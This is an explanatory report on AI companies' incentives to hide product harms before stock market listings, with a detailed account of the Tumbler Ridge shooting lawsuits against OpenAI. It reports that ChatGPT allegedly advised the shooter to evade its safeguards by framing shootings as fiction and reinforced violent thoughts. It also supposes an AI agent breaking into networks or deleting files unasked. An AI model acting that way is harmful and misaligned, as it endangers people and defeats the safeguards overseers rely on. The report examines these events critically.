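# Reporting AI product harms before a stock market listing: company incentives and employee whistleblowing

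## Stock market listings, AI harms and who can report them

The plaintiffs in 37 US lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of failing to warn the police about a user whose account it had already shut down. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and that the company flatly denied that public relations played any part. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, so the suits raise the question of whether a company might stay silent about a dangerous user to protect a planned listing.

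An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. A company preparing for an IPO wants a high share price, which bad news about its products can lower, but American law requires it to tell investors some of that news. AI companies have a growing amount of such news. Before the thirty newest Tumbler Ridge suits were filed on 2 September 2026, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of the dangers.

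### How a listing works

A US company may not offer or sell shares to the public until it has registered the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, or qualified for an exemption. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, companies typically register on Form S-1. The main part of this registration statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its finances. It also includes warnings, called risk factors, about what could reduce the value of the shares.

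The company first sends the SEC a draft registration statement, and SEC staff reply with questions and requests for changes. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, this review stays nonpublic if the company promises to publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the round of meetings at which executives pitch the shares to investors. (If there is no road show, the 15 days are counted back from the date on which the company wants the registration to take effect.) The company can announce that a draft exists, but until publication only SEC staff and the company's own executives, lawyers, auditors and bankers can read it. Dujmovic's *OpenAI’s Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO* lists the risk factors, executive pay, the ownership table and management's discussion of the business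 among the information investors are missing in OpenAI's case.

SEC staff could therefore read about a product harm months before anyone who might buy the shares. They check whether the document tells investors enough, but they are not responsible for making the product safer.

The JOBS Act, the 2012 statute that allows confidential drafts, covers smaller firms. Companies of OpenAI's size rely instead on an SEC staff policy, and the law firm WSGR warns that the statute's guarantee of confidentiality does not extend to them. It advises such companies to consider the SEC's Rule 83, a procedure for asking the agency to withhold documents requested under freedom-of-information law. LexBlog, a network of lawyers' blogs, notes that a draft may stay secret permanently if the company drops the offering. A harm that appeared only in an abandoned draft might therefore never reach the public by this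 route.

When a company publishes its S-1, the document goes onto EDGAR, the SEC's free online database, where anyone can read it, including investors, journalists, lawyers and the company's own staff. The earlier drafts go up too, so readers can see which warnings the company added or removed. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed its public S-1 on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November, so outsiders had 24 days to read it first.

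The SEC releases its letters to and from the company later, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm. For Anthropic that means mid-December at the earliest. Its first shareholders could read the company's final text but not SEC staff's questions about it.

During the road show, investors receive a preliminary prospectus, which bankers call a "red herring" after a notice printed on it in red. The notice, reproduced by the exam-preparation site Achievable, bars anyone from selling the shares or accepting offers for them before the registration takes effect. Anyone can read the prospectus, but the meetings are mainly for large funds, whose managers can question the executives directly. Small investors seldom get that chance, even when they make up a sizeable part of the sale. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its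 IPO shares for them, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

The SEC normally declares the registration effective once its staff have no further comments. This permits the company to sell its shares, but it is not a judgement on whether they are a good investment or whether the company's products are safe. The company and its banks set the price, publish a final prospectus and complete the sale. Trading usually begins within a day, and from then on the company reports publicly through quarterly and annual filings, and through shorter notices after certain major events.

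When a company lists, employees and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a promise to the banks running the sale that they will not sell their shares for a set period, often about six months. The terms vary. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Because of the lock-up, an employee who knows of an unreported harm may, for some months after the listing, also hold shares that would lose value if the harm became public. The lock-up does not restrict what the employee may read or say.

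### Where the three companies stand

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, so stock market investors can buy into xAI only through SpaceX. SpaceX planned to list on 12 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The Paypers, a payments news site, put its expected valuation at $1.75 trillion. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

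Reports differ on what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, and that they opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.3 trillion, while *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at about $1.76 trillion. At $97 a share, the lower figure implies about 13.4 billion shares and the higher one about 18.1 billion. Probably only the higher count includes stock options and other shares promised to employees. CBS News gave a value of more than $2 trillion at the day's peak of $114.99, which fits the higher count. According to Nolan, the value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

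OpenAI has submitted a draft IPO filing to the SEC but has not set a listing date. It disclosed the draft in June, about a week after Anthropic said on 1 June that it was moving toward an IPO (AP, 2026). The first explanations for a delay were financial. According to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, advisers pointed to volatile technology stocks and SpaceX's weak share price since listing, and Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman gave a different reason, telling *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that the IPO would not come in 2026. Estrada (2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

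Both explanations may be true, and outsiders have little evidence about which matters more. In November OpenAI reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is above Altman's reported minimum, yet the company did not bring the date forward, which slightly supports the safety explanation. But the markets were also still unsettled, with US share indexes hitting seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and in December he called 2027 "most likely" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*).

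| Company | Main dates | Valuation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, with its subsidiary xAI | Listed June 2026 (planned for 12 June) | $1.75 trillion expected before listing | Public company |
| Anthropic | Public S-1 on 26 October 2026; first trading on 19 November | $1.3 trillion or $1.76 trillion at first close, depending on the report; nearer $1 trillion by late November | Public company |
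| OpenAI | Confidential draft in June 2026; delay announced in September | $852 billion in March 2026; $1.25 trillion reported in November, both private | Private company; 2027 "most likely" |

A listing can influence a company's decisions long before the first date in such a table. In April 2026, two months before the draft, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company in an interview as "acting with the good hygiene of a public company" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI made its decision about the Tumbler Ridge user even earlier, in June 2025. To show that the listing influenced that decision, the plaintiffs would need evidence of what executives were planning at the time, which filing dates cannot provide.

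### What a company may have to report

In the Tumbler Ridge case the danger came from a person. AI companies run software that scans conversations for signs of violence, and staff review what it flags. If they find a user who threatens others, the company can report that user to the police, which is called a referral. The company may be the only party that has seen the threat. It also has to judge from text alone whether the user is planning violence, writing fiction or venting, and if it wrongly reports someone, police go to the door of a person who has done nothing. OpenAI's published rule is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026).

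A model can also do damage itself. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, might break into another firm's network or delete a customer's files without being asked to. There may be no dangerous user to report. The company's own model or its safeguards failed, and that counts as a safety incident even if nobody was harmed. The network's owner may well notice the break-in, but the developer usually holds the records that show how the model came to do it.

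Some cases fit both descriptions. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was both a defective product and a place where a dangerous person talked. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects treating chatbots as defective products and sees the matter as a free speech issue.

Some internal warnings concern harm that has not happened. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, three days before the planned listing. According to Claims Journal, Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety, particularly with Grok, "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that an xAI co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The two companies did not immediately respond to requests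 for comment.

A warning of this kind concerns harm that has not happened yet, so there is no victim or date to point to. Managers who ignore it may be lucky for years, and if they act on it and nothing goes wrong, nobody can be sure that the danger was real. A manager can dismiss such a warning in good faith, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from burying it.

### Who needs to know, and who can tell them

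The police quickly need a name and a reason to act. Reports that a model behaved strangely in a test are much less useful to them, but safety regulators, the public bodies that oversee AI developers, can use these reports because they look for patterns across companies and want to hear about near misses. Investors have a claim to material information, meaning information important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. One injury, however terrible, may not be material at a company worth a trillion dollars, though the lawsuits and new laws that follow from it might be.

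The people affected have the most at stake. Someone threatened by a user needs a warning in time to get away, and an injured person or a bereaved family needs to know what the company knew. The general public needs less detail, but enough to decide whether to use a product or press for regulation.

Telling one of these audiences often leaves the others uninformed. A police referral is private. A prospectus is public, but it can be very general. Nolan notes the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Readers could not tell from that warning whether a particular incident had taken place.

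The company has the first chance to report, because it holds the records. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to this arrangement because the people who examine the safety systems also make money from them, and wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. Goldman worries that overly strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to those who need them. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that a company lets examine its models, records or staff, may also find a problem, but it depends on the access the company grants.

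A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. The law protects only some of these reports. Kim describes complaints made inside xAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went to the public instead, resigning in September 2026 and explaining the decision on social media. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon addressed a protest of more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters.

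## What a company gains and loses by disclosing a harm before it lists

If a company about to sell shares discloses a harm that investors don't know about, they will pay less for the shares. If it conceals the harm, they will pay more and lose money when the truth comes out. Concealment benefits existing owners at the expense of new shareholders, but only on shares sold before then, because the shares the existing owners keep also fall in value.

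The gain from silence is therefore:

(true loss in value) × (fraction of the shares sold before the truth emerges)

and its expected cost is:

(chance of exposure) × (extra penalty for having concealed the harm)

A company profits from staying silent about a harm if the gain is larger than the expected cost. That cost includes only the losses it would have avoided by disclosing the harm in time, such as fines, compensation for misled investors and lost business from customers who no longer trust it.

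In a hypothetical example, a company is worth $800 billion, and a harm will reduce its value by 1%, or $8 billion. If the company hides the harm and is exposed, it pays an extra penalty of $4 billion. If investors buy 5% of the shares before they learn of the harm, they overpay by $0.4 billion. A 10% chance of paying $4 billion also comes to $0.4 billion, so the company gains from silence only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If investors buy 25% of the shares, they overpay by $2 billion, and the threshold rises to 50%.

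| Shares sold before the truth emerges | Gain to the old shareholders | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | 20% |
| 25% | $2 billion | 50% |
| 50% | $4 billion | 100% |

AI companies start near the top of this table. SpaceX raised $75 billion, about 4% of its expected valuation, and Anthropic sold roughly 5% to 7% of its shares, depending on how they are counted. The fraction grows later, as lock-ups end and employees and early investors sell. A company therefore gains little by hiding a harm only until its first day of trading, but may gain a good deal if it can hide the harm for a year.

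Whistleblowers can change how likely managers think exposure is. If the company sells 5% of its shares and managers put the chance of exposure at 5%, they expect silence to leave existing shareholders $0.2 billion better off. If they learn that an employee is considering speaking out and raise their estimate to 15%, they expect silence to leave those shareholders $0.2 billion worse off.

The chance of exposure also rises with the number of people who know. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing the harm, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is just under 10% with ten people and 50% with 69. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since one person speaking out may encourage others. A company can protect a secret by telling fewer people or by deterring them from talking, though legal protection for whistleblowers weakens that deterrent. Even a written complaint that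 goes only to a manager could increase the penalty if the harm is exposed, because it is evidence that the company knew.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the whole penalty as a loss to the old shareholders. In practice, the company pays the fine, and by then new shareholders own part of the company. If the new shareholders own 25%, the old shareholders bear $3 billion of the $4 billion penalty, and the threshold rises from 50% to about 67%.

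More seriously, the formula assumes the company will lose the $8 billion whatever it says. That is reasonable for a defect that will keep causing accidents until someone notices, but not for a harm that costs the company money only if somebody finds out, such as an injury that the victim never connects with a chatbot. Disclosure then costs $8 billion, while silence costs $12 billion if the harm is exposed and nothing if it isn't. Silence therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three, even for a company that sells no shares. Much of the motive for hiding a harm exists without a listing, so evidence that an AI company kept quiet does not by itself show that the IPO was the reason.

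Disclosure might also force the company to postpone its offering. If a delay cost $1 billion in the first example, the gain from silence would rise from $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 35%. The cost of waiting depends on how badly the company needs the money. OpenAI has reportedly been able to raise private money while it waits, but a company running out of cash might not be able to.

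Executives decide whether to disclose a harm, and their interests differ from those of the shareholders as a group. John Campbell, an accounting professor at the University of Georgia, explains in Terry College of Business' *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* that chief executives hold back bad news because they fear for their jobs and hope good news will offset it. An executive may also expect to leave before the harm surfaces. But executives can be sued personally, which may frighten them more than a fine that the company pays.

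The formula also leaves out harm to the public. If a hidden danger injures ten more people during the months of silence, their injuries count only to the extent that they later cost the company money. Staying silent can therefore profit shareholders even when it does far more damage than they gain.

### Why silence ought to fail, and why it often works

So far the example has assumed that investors infer nothing from a company's silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers why that would be a mistake. Suppose five companies are about to list, worth $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion, depending on how much hidden harm their products have done. Each can prove its value at no cost. Investors know the five values but not which company has which.

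If all five companies stay silent, investors will pay the average, $60 billion, for any of them. The two most valuable companies can get more by proving what they are worth, so they do. Investors will then pay only $40 billion, the average of the other three, so the $60 billion company does the same. The average falls to $30 billion, the $40 billion company discloses too, and investors can work out that the one still silent is worth $20 billion. Economists call this unraveling. Where it works, nobody overpays, and a company gains nothing by concealing a harm.

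Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling can stop early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose each company must spend $15 billion to prove its value. The $60 billion company still discloses, because it is left with $45 billion. The $40 billion company would be left with $25 billion, so it stays silent, as does the $20 billion company, and investors value each of them at $30 billion. An AI company that publishes an incident in detail may teach attackers how to repeat it or show competitors how its systems work. These risks can keep a company quiet about fairly mild news, so investors would be wrong to assume that every silent company is hiding a disaster.

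Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that investors may not know whether a company has any news to disclose. Suppose each of the five companies has an even chance of never having examined its products, and one that hasn't cannot prove it. Such a company is worth $60 billion on average and stays silent because it has nothing to disclose. A company that has looked and found itself worth $20 billion can also stay silent, because investors can't tell the two apart. Investors will pay about $51 billion for any company that says nothing.

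Dye's argument fits AI companies better than Verrecchia's because outsiders seldom know what a safety team has found. Before news of the Tumbler Ridge account came out, investors had no reason to ask why OpenAI had not mentioned it. An uncomfortable implication of Dye's argument is that a company could avoid having bad news by investigating less.

For years, some medical device manufacturers could report injuries and malfunctions to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database that few outsiders had heard of. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Colleen Cunningham and Jennifer Kao on what happened after this reporting program ended in 2019. Former industry insiders recalled that sales representatives could make their devices seem safer by leaving out the hidden reports. Doctors did not know the reports existed, so they did not know to ask the FDA for them.

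A legal duty to disclose harms can make a company's silence more reassuring to investors. If investors believe that companies obey the law, they take the absence of a warning as good news, and a company that illegally hides a harm without being caught sells its shares at full price. The duty therefore works only if companies expect to be caught when they break it.

### Do companies flatter their accounts before listing?

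Few AI companies have listed, so the evidence comes from other industries, and much of it concerns financial accounts. Researchers look at accruals, the adjustments that account for the difference between reported profit and cash flow. A company makes a positive accrual when, for example, it counts a sale before the customer has paid. Most accruals are legitimate, but unusually large ones may mean that managers are overstating profits.

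Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, examined 1,649 US companies that listed between 1980 and 1992. They estimated each company's expected accruals from its industry and sales growth, and treated the rest as the managers' choice. The quarter of companies with the most aggressive accruals returned roughly 20% less over the following three years than the most conservative quarter. This is consistent with investors having overpaid because of flattering accounts. They say, however, that their evidence does not prove that managers flattered the accounts on purpose.

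Aggressive accounting may also have hurt the companies. Of the roughly 412 companies in each quartile, 170 of the most conservative later sold additional shares, compared with 152 of the most aggressive. The difference is small, but an AI company that expects to keep raising money from investors has some reason to care about it.

*Earnings quality at initial public offerings* (Ball and Shivakumar, 2008) reached the opposite conclusion, that companies report more conservatively when they list because auditors, regulators, the press and potential litigants are watching. The study covered about 393 British companies that listed in the 1990s. It also questioned how Teoh and colleagues had measured accruals. They divided each company's accruals by its assets from a year earlier, before the IPO money came in, so a company that spent the new money on inventory would appear to have very large accruals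 even if it had manipulated nothing.

Timing explains much of the disagreement. Teoh and colleagues used accounts for the whole year of the IPO, including months after the sale. *When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?* (Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues, 2017) examined about 3,400 US listings from 1990 to 2013 quarter by quarter. It found no sign of inflated profits in the last results published before the IPO. The signs appeared in the quarter before the lock-up ended and the quarter in which it ended, when early investors were about to sell.

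The timing of the lock-up's end also supports this reading. Unexplained accruals for the financial year of the IPO averaged 1.9% of assets when the lock-up ended in that year, but were indistinguishable from zero when it ended in the following year.

This is roughly what the formula predicts, since the fraction sold jumps when the lock-up ends. For a company that listed in November 2026 with a standard 180-day lock-up, the temptation would be strongest in the spring of 2027, after the public has stopped thinking about the IPO. But the inflation was concentrated in companies that few analysts followed and that faced little risk of lawsuits. Anthropic and SpaceX are well known, and AI companies already face many lawsuits. The typical company in these studies was also very small. The median market value in the sample of Teoh and colleagues was $66 million, about one fifteen-thousandth of a trillion-dollar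 company's.

More recent figures also suggest that scrutiny works. In *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Youngki Jang and Jung Eun Park report that of 1,922 US companies that listed between 2002 and 2023, 156, or about 8%, had to correct accounts they had published before listing. Only 41 did so during registration; the other 115 were already trading. Even so, the newly listed companies were less likely than comparable public companies to issue such corrections after their offerings.

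Before anyone announced their errors, the 115 companies paid their banks and auditors more than other companies did, and sold their shares further below the first day's trading price. Investors and advisers apparently sensed that something was wrong, which is a partial version of unraveling.

None of this applies neatly to product harms. An outside auditor checks a company's accounts, and an inflated profit tends to show up later when the cash doesn't arrive. A company's records of dangerous chats or misbehaving models get no comparable audit, and a harm left out of them may never surface. So honest accounting is only weak evidence that a company reports honestly about safety.

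### Does bad news come out late?

An AI company deciding whether to disclose a harm faces a choice more like delaying bad news than like accounting. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) reasoned that if managers release good news at once but let bad news build up, share prices should fall more on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. They found this pattern in dividend announcements and managers' own forecasts, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The inference is indirect, because nobody outside the company can see what managers knew or when.

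Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, tried to detect withheld bad news by looking at short selling, which is betting that a share will fall. They took unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a company had bad news it was not sharing, and found that such companies disclosed less bad news than others. The method needs publicly traded shares, so nobody could have used it on OpenAI or Anthropic before a listing.

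Of the three studies, *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies* (Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder, 2014) is the closest to the case of a new listing. It examined what companies announced around the end of the lock-up. Managers delayed bad news so that influential early investors could sell at better prices, and the delays were longer when venture capitalists owned more of the company. There was no significant delay when the risk of a lawsuit was high or when managers were selling their own shares. The lawsuit finding suggests that a larger expected penalty changes behavior, which is consistent with the formula. It also gives some reason to expect less delay from AI companies if they think a court would hear about the harm. However, all three studies concern news that is material to investors, and a single injury may not be.

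### Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

Investor pressure could also cause harms by leading managers to spend less on preventing them. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates at US workplaces were higher when the company had just met or narrowly beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts than when it had missed them or beaten them comfortably. Companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. Ozel put the increase in injuries at 10% to 15% in a university press release, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017).

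This suggests that AI companies face a risk that begins after the listing, when they have quarterly forecasts to meet. A company can cut spending on safety testing and on the staff who review flagged chats without any visible effect that quarter. Still, the injured people in this study were employees, who can complain, refuse to work or join a union, while chatbot users have less leverage and bystanders have none.

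Whether being listed makes a company more dangerous overall is disputed. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in US coal mines "deteriorates dramatically" under public ownership, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they explain that theory could not have settled the question, because listed companies can raise money more easily and so have less need to skimp on safety, but private owners may have close ties to the community around the mine.

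*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), by contrast, compares workplaces across a range of industries and finds lower injury rates at listed companies. In a simple comparison, their average rate was 8.4, about 8% below the 9.1 at private companies. The authors attribute the difference to more newspaper coverage of safety problems at listed companies and stricter inspections by regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

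Stock analysts may add to this attention, even though their forecasts put pressure on companies. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates.

These results are compatible because a listing brings both financial pressure and scrutiny. A coal mine gets little press until its owner is a listed company, but reporters, regulators and lawyers were watching OpenAI long before it filed a draft registration statement with the SEC. A listing may therefore add less scrutiny for AI companies than it did for the companies in these studies, while the financial pressure would be just as new.

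Only one of these studies concerns AI products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared for sale. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for clinical testing, medical specialty and year of clearance, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for listed companies' devices as for other devices, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6).

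Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no reported clinical testing, compared with 78% from established listed companies and 97% from smaller listed ones. But a recall also discloses a fault, and listed companies may sell more units, hear about more faults and admit them sooner. If so, the figures would partly reflect good behavior. The study also does not follow companies through a listing, so it cannot show that going public changed anything.

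The best evidence that disclosure itself improves safety comes from mining. The 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law changed only where investors would see them. Christensen and colleagues compared mines under this rule with other mines. Woody summarizes their results for 151 mine owners in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but productivity also fell.

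Investors also reacted to individual warnings. An earlier version of the work, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reports that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when a mine could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. For the $800 billion company in the example, the same percentage loss would be about $3 billion. An AI incident may have a larger or smaller effect, but the mining result shows that investors can react to a danger before it has hurt anyone.

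Repeating known facts in a financial report was enough to change how mines operated. The effect could be larger for AI companies, because much of what they would report is not public. But they could also evade the reporting more easily, because they mostly keep their own records of incidents and decide what to include, whereas a mine's owner only has to copy out the violations that federal inspectors have recorded.

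## Whether to report a dangerous user to the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people.

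OpenAI says it would report the same account today. The company and the people suing it disagree about why it did not report the account in 2025 and whether the law required it to.

### From the flagged account to the courts

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not detect the second account. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

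On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Around two dozen others were injured. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices much of British Columbia.

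In April, Altman apologized in a letter to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." A few days later, on 29 April, seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They also called ChatGPT a defective product, alleging that the model Van Rootselaar used, GPT-4o, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" (Michigan Public quotes the complaint).

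Thirty students, teachers and other witnesses filed their own suits on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued on 21 September. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). To prove that, they would need to show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025 and that it would still have made a difference the following February.

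OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes motions in which the company said the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said the province had sued in California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

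In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had sought secrecy, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and a US statute on electronic communications, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor any provincial body had asked for it. She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and the names of some third parties, and ordered the plaintiffs to publish their complaints, with the quoted chats, on 8 December. The parties still had to negotiate over the complete logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

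OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. It filed the motion some weeks earlier, but a less redacted version became public only on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In the motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

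Those figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT simply encouraged her, but they help less on the failure to warn, because the company might have noticed a user whose requests the model refused 1,800 times. OpenAI adds that in the fall of 2025, after a run of cautious replies, she complained about the newer ChatGPT and cut her use by more than 90%. OpenAI had banned her first account by then, so she was presumably using another. The model was apparently recognizing dangerous requests from someone OpenAI had already banned, without anyone at the company realizing who she was.

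According to The Canadian Press, the magazine *Mother Jones* found that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If that is right, a fictional framing should not have reassured a reviewer much.

### How a flagged chat reaches the police

OpenAI described its procedure the day before the seven families sued, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Its main steps are:

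1. Software scans users' conversations and behavior for signs of danger.
2. Trained reviewers read whatever the software flags, together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior. They can dismiss the case, treat it as a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer investigation.
3. If the user has committed a serious enough breach, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another.
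4. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against a fixed set of criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI notifies the police.

The description leaves out who makes the final decision. The case reached at least the third step in June 2025, and the debate among a dozen employees suggests that it reached the fourth.

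A company spokesperson told the *Journal* that the threshold at the time was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." The newer wording drops "serious physical" but still requires the risk to be imminent. The change in how staff apply the threshold may matter more. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing. Reviewers presumably gave those details more weight before.

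Requiring a threat to be imminent works badly for attacks that people plan over months. The shooting was eight months away when OpenAI reviewed the account, so staff may have applied the old rule correctly and still made a terrible mistake. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people," while OpenAI says it did not find "credible and imminent planning." These accounts may be partly compatible, since reviewers could have thought the threat was credible but not imminent.

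O'Leary wrote on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago." The company may therefore have relaxed the rule before the attack without rechecking the accounts it had cleared under the old one. Solomon later asked OpenAI to recheck messages it had flagged over the previous year. Altman told him that reassessments were already under way, according to The Logic.

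OpenAI typically referred only 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes a later *Journal* report. At a meeting, some employees pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. OpenAI's April description of the new procedure does not include the number of referrals, so it does not show whether the more flexible criteria have increased referrals.

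### Who made the decision?

Press accounts of the debate differ on who decided not to alert the police, which matters a great deal in court. Christian, in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, writes that employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police and the leaders opted not to. The Decoder also attributes the decision to management. But Fortune (2026) reports that the staff debated the question and decided against a referral themselves, which would mean that nobody overruled the safety team. All three were relaying the same *Journal* report.

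The September complaints also allege that the safety team recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled it. They allege "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, the head of the global affairs team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use this phrase for something their client believes but does not know firsthand. American courts often allow such allegations at the start of a case, when the other side holds the records, but they are not evidence.

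| Claim | Support so far | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police | Letters by O'Leary and Altman | Agrees |
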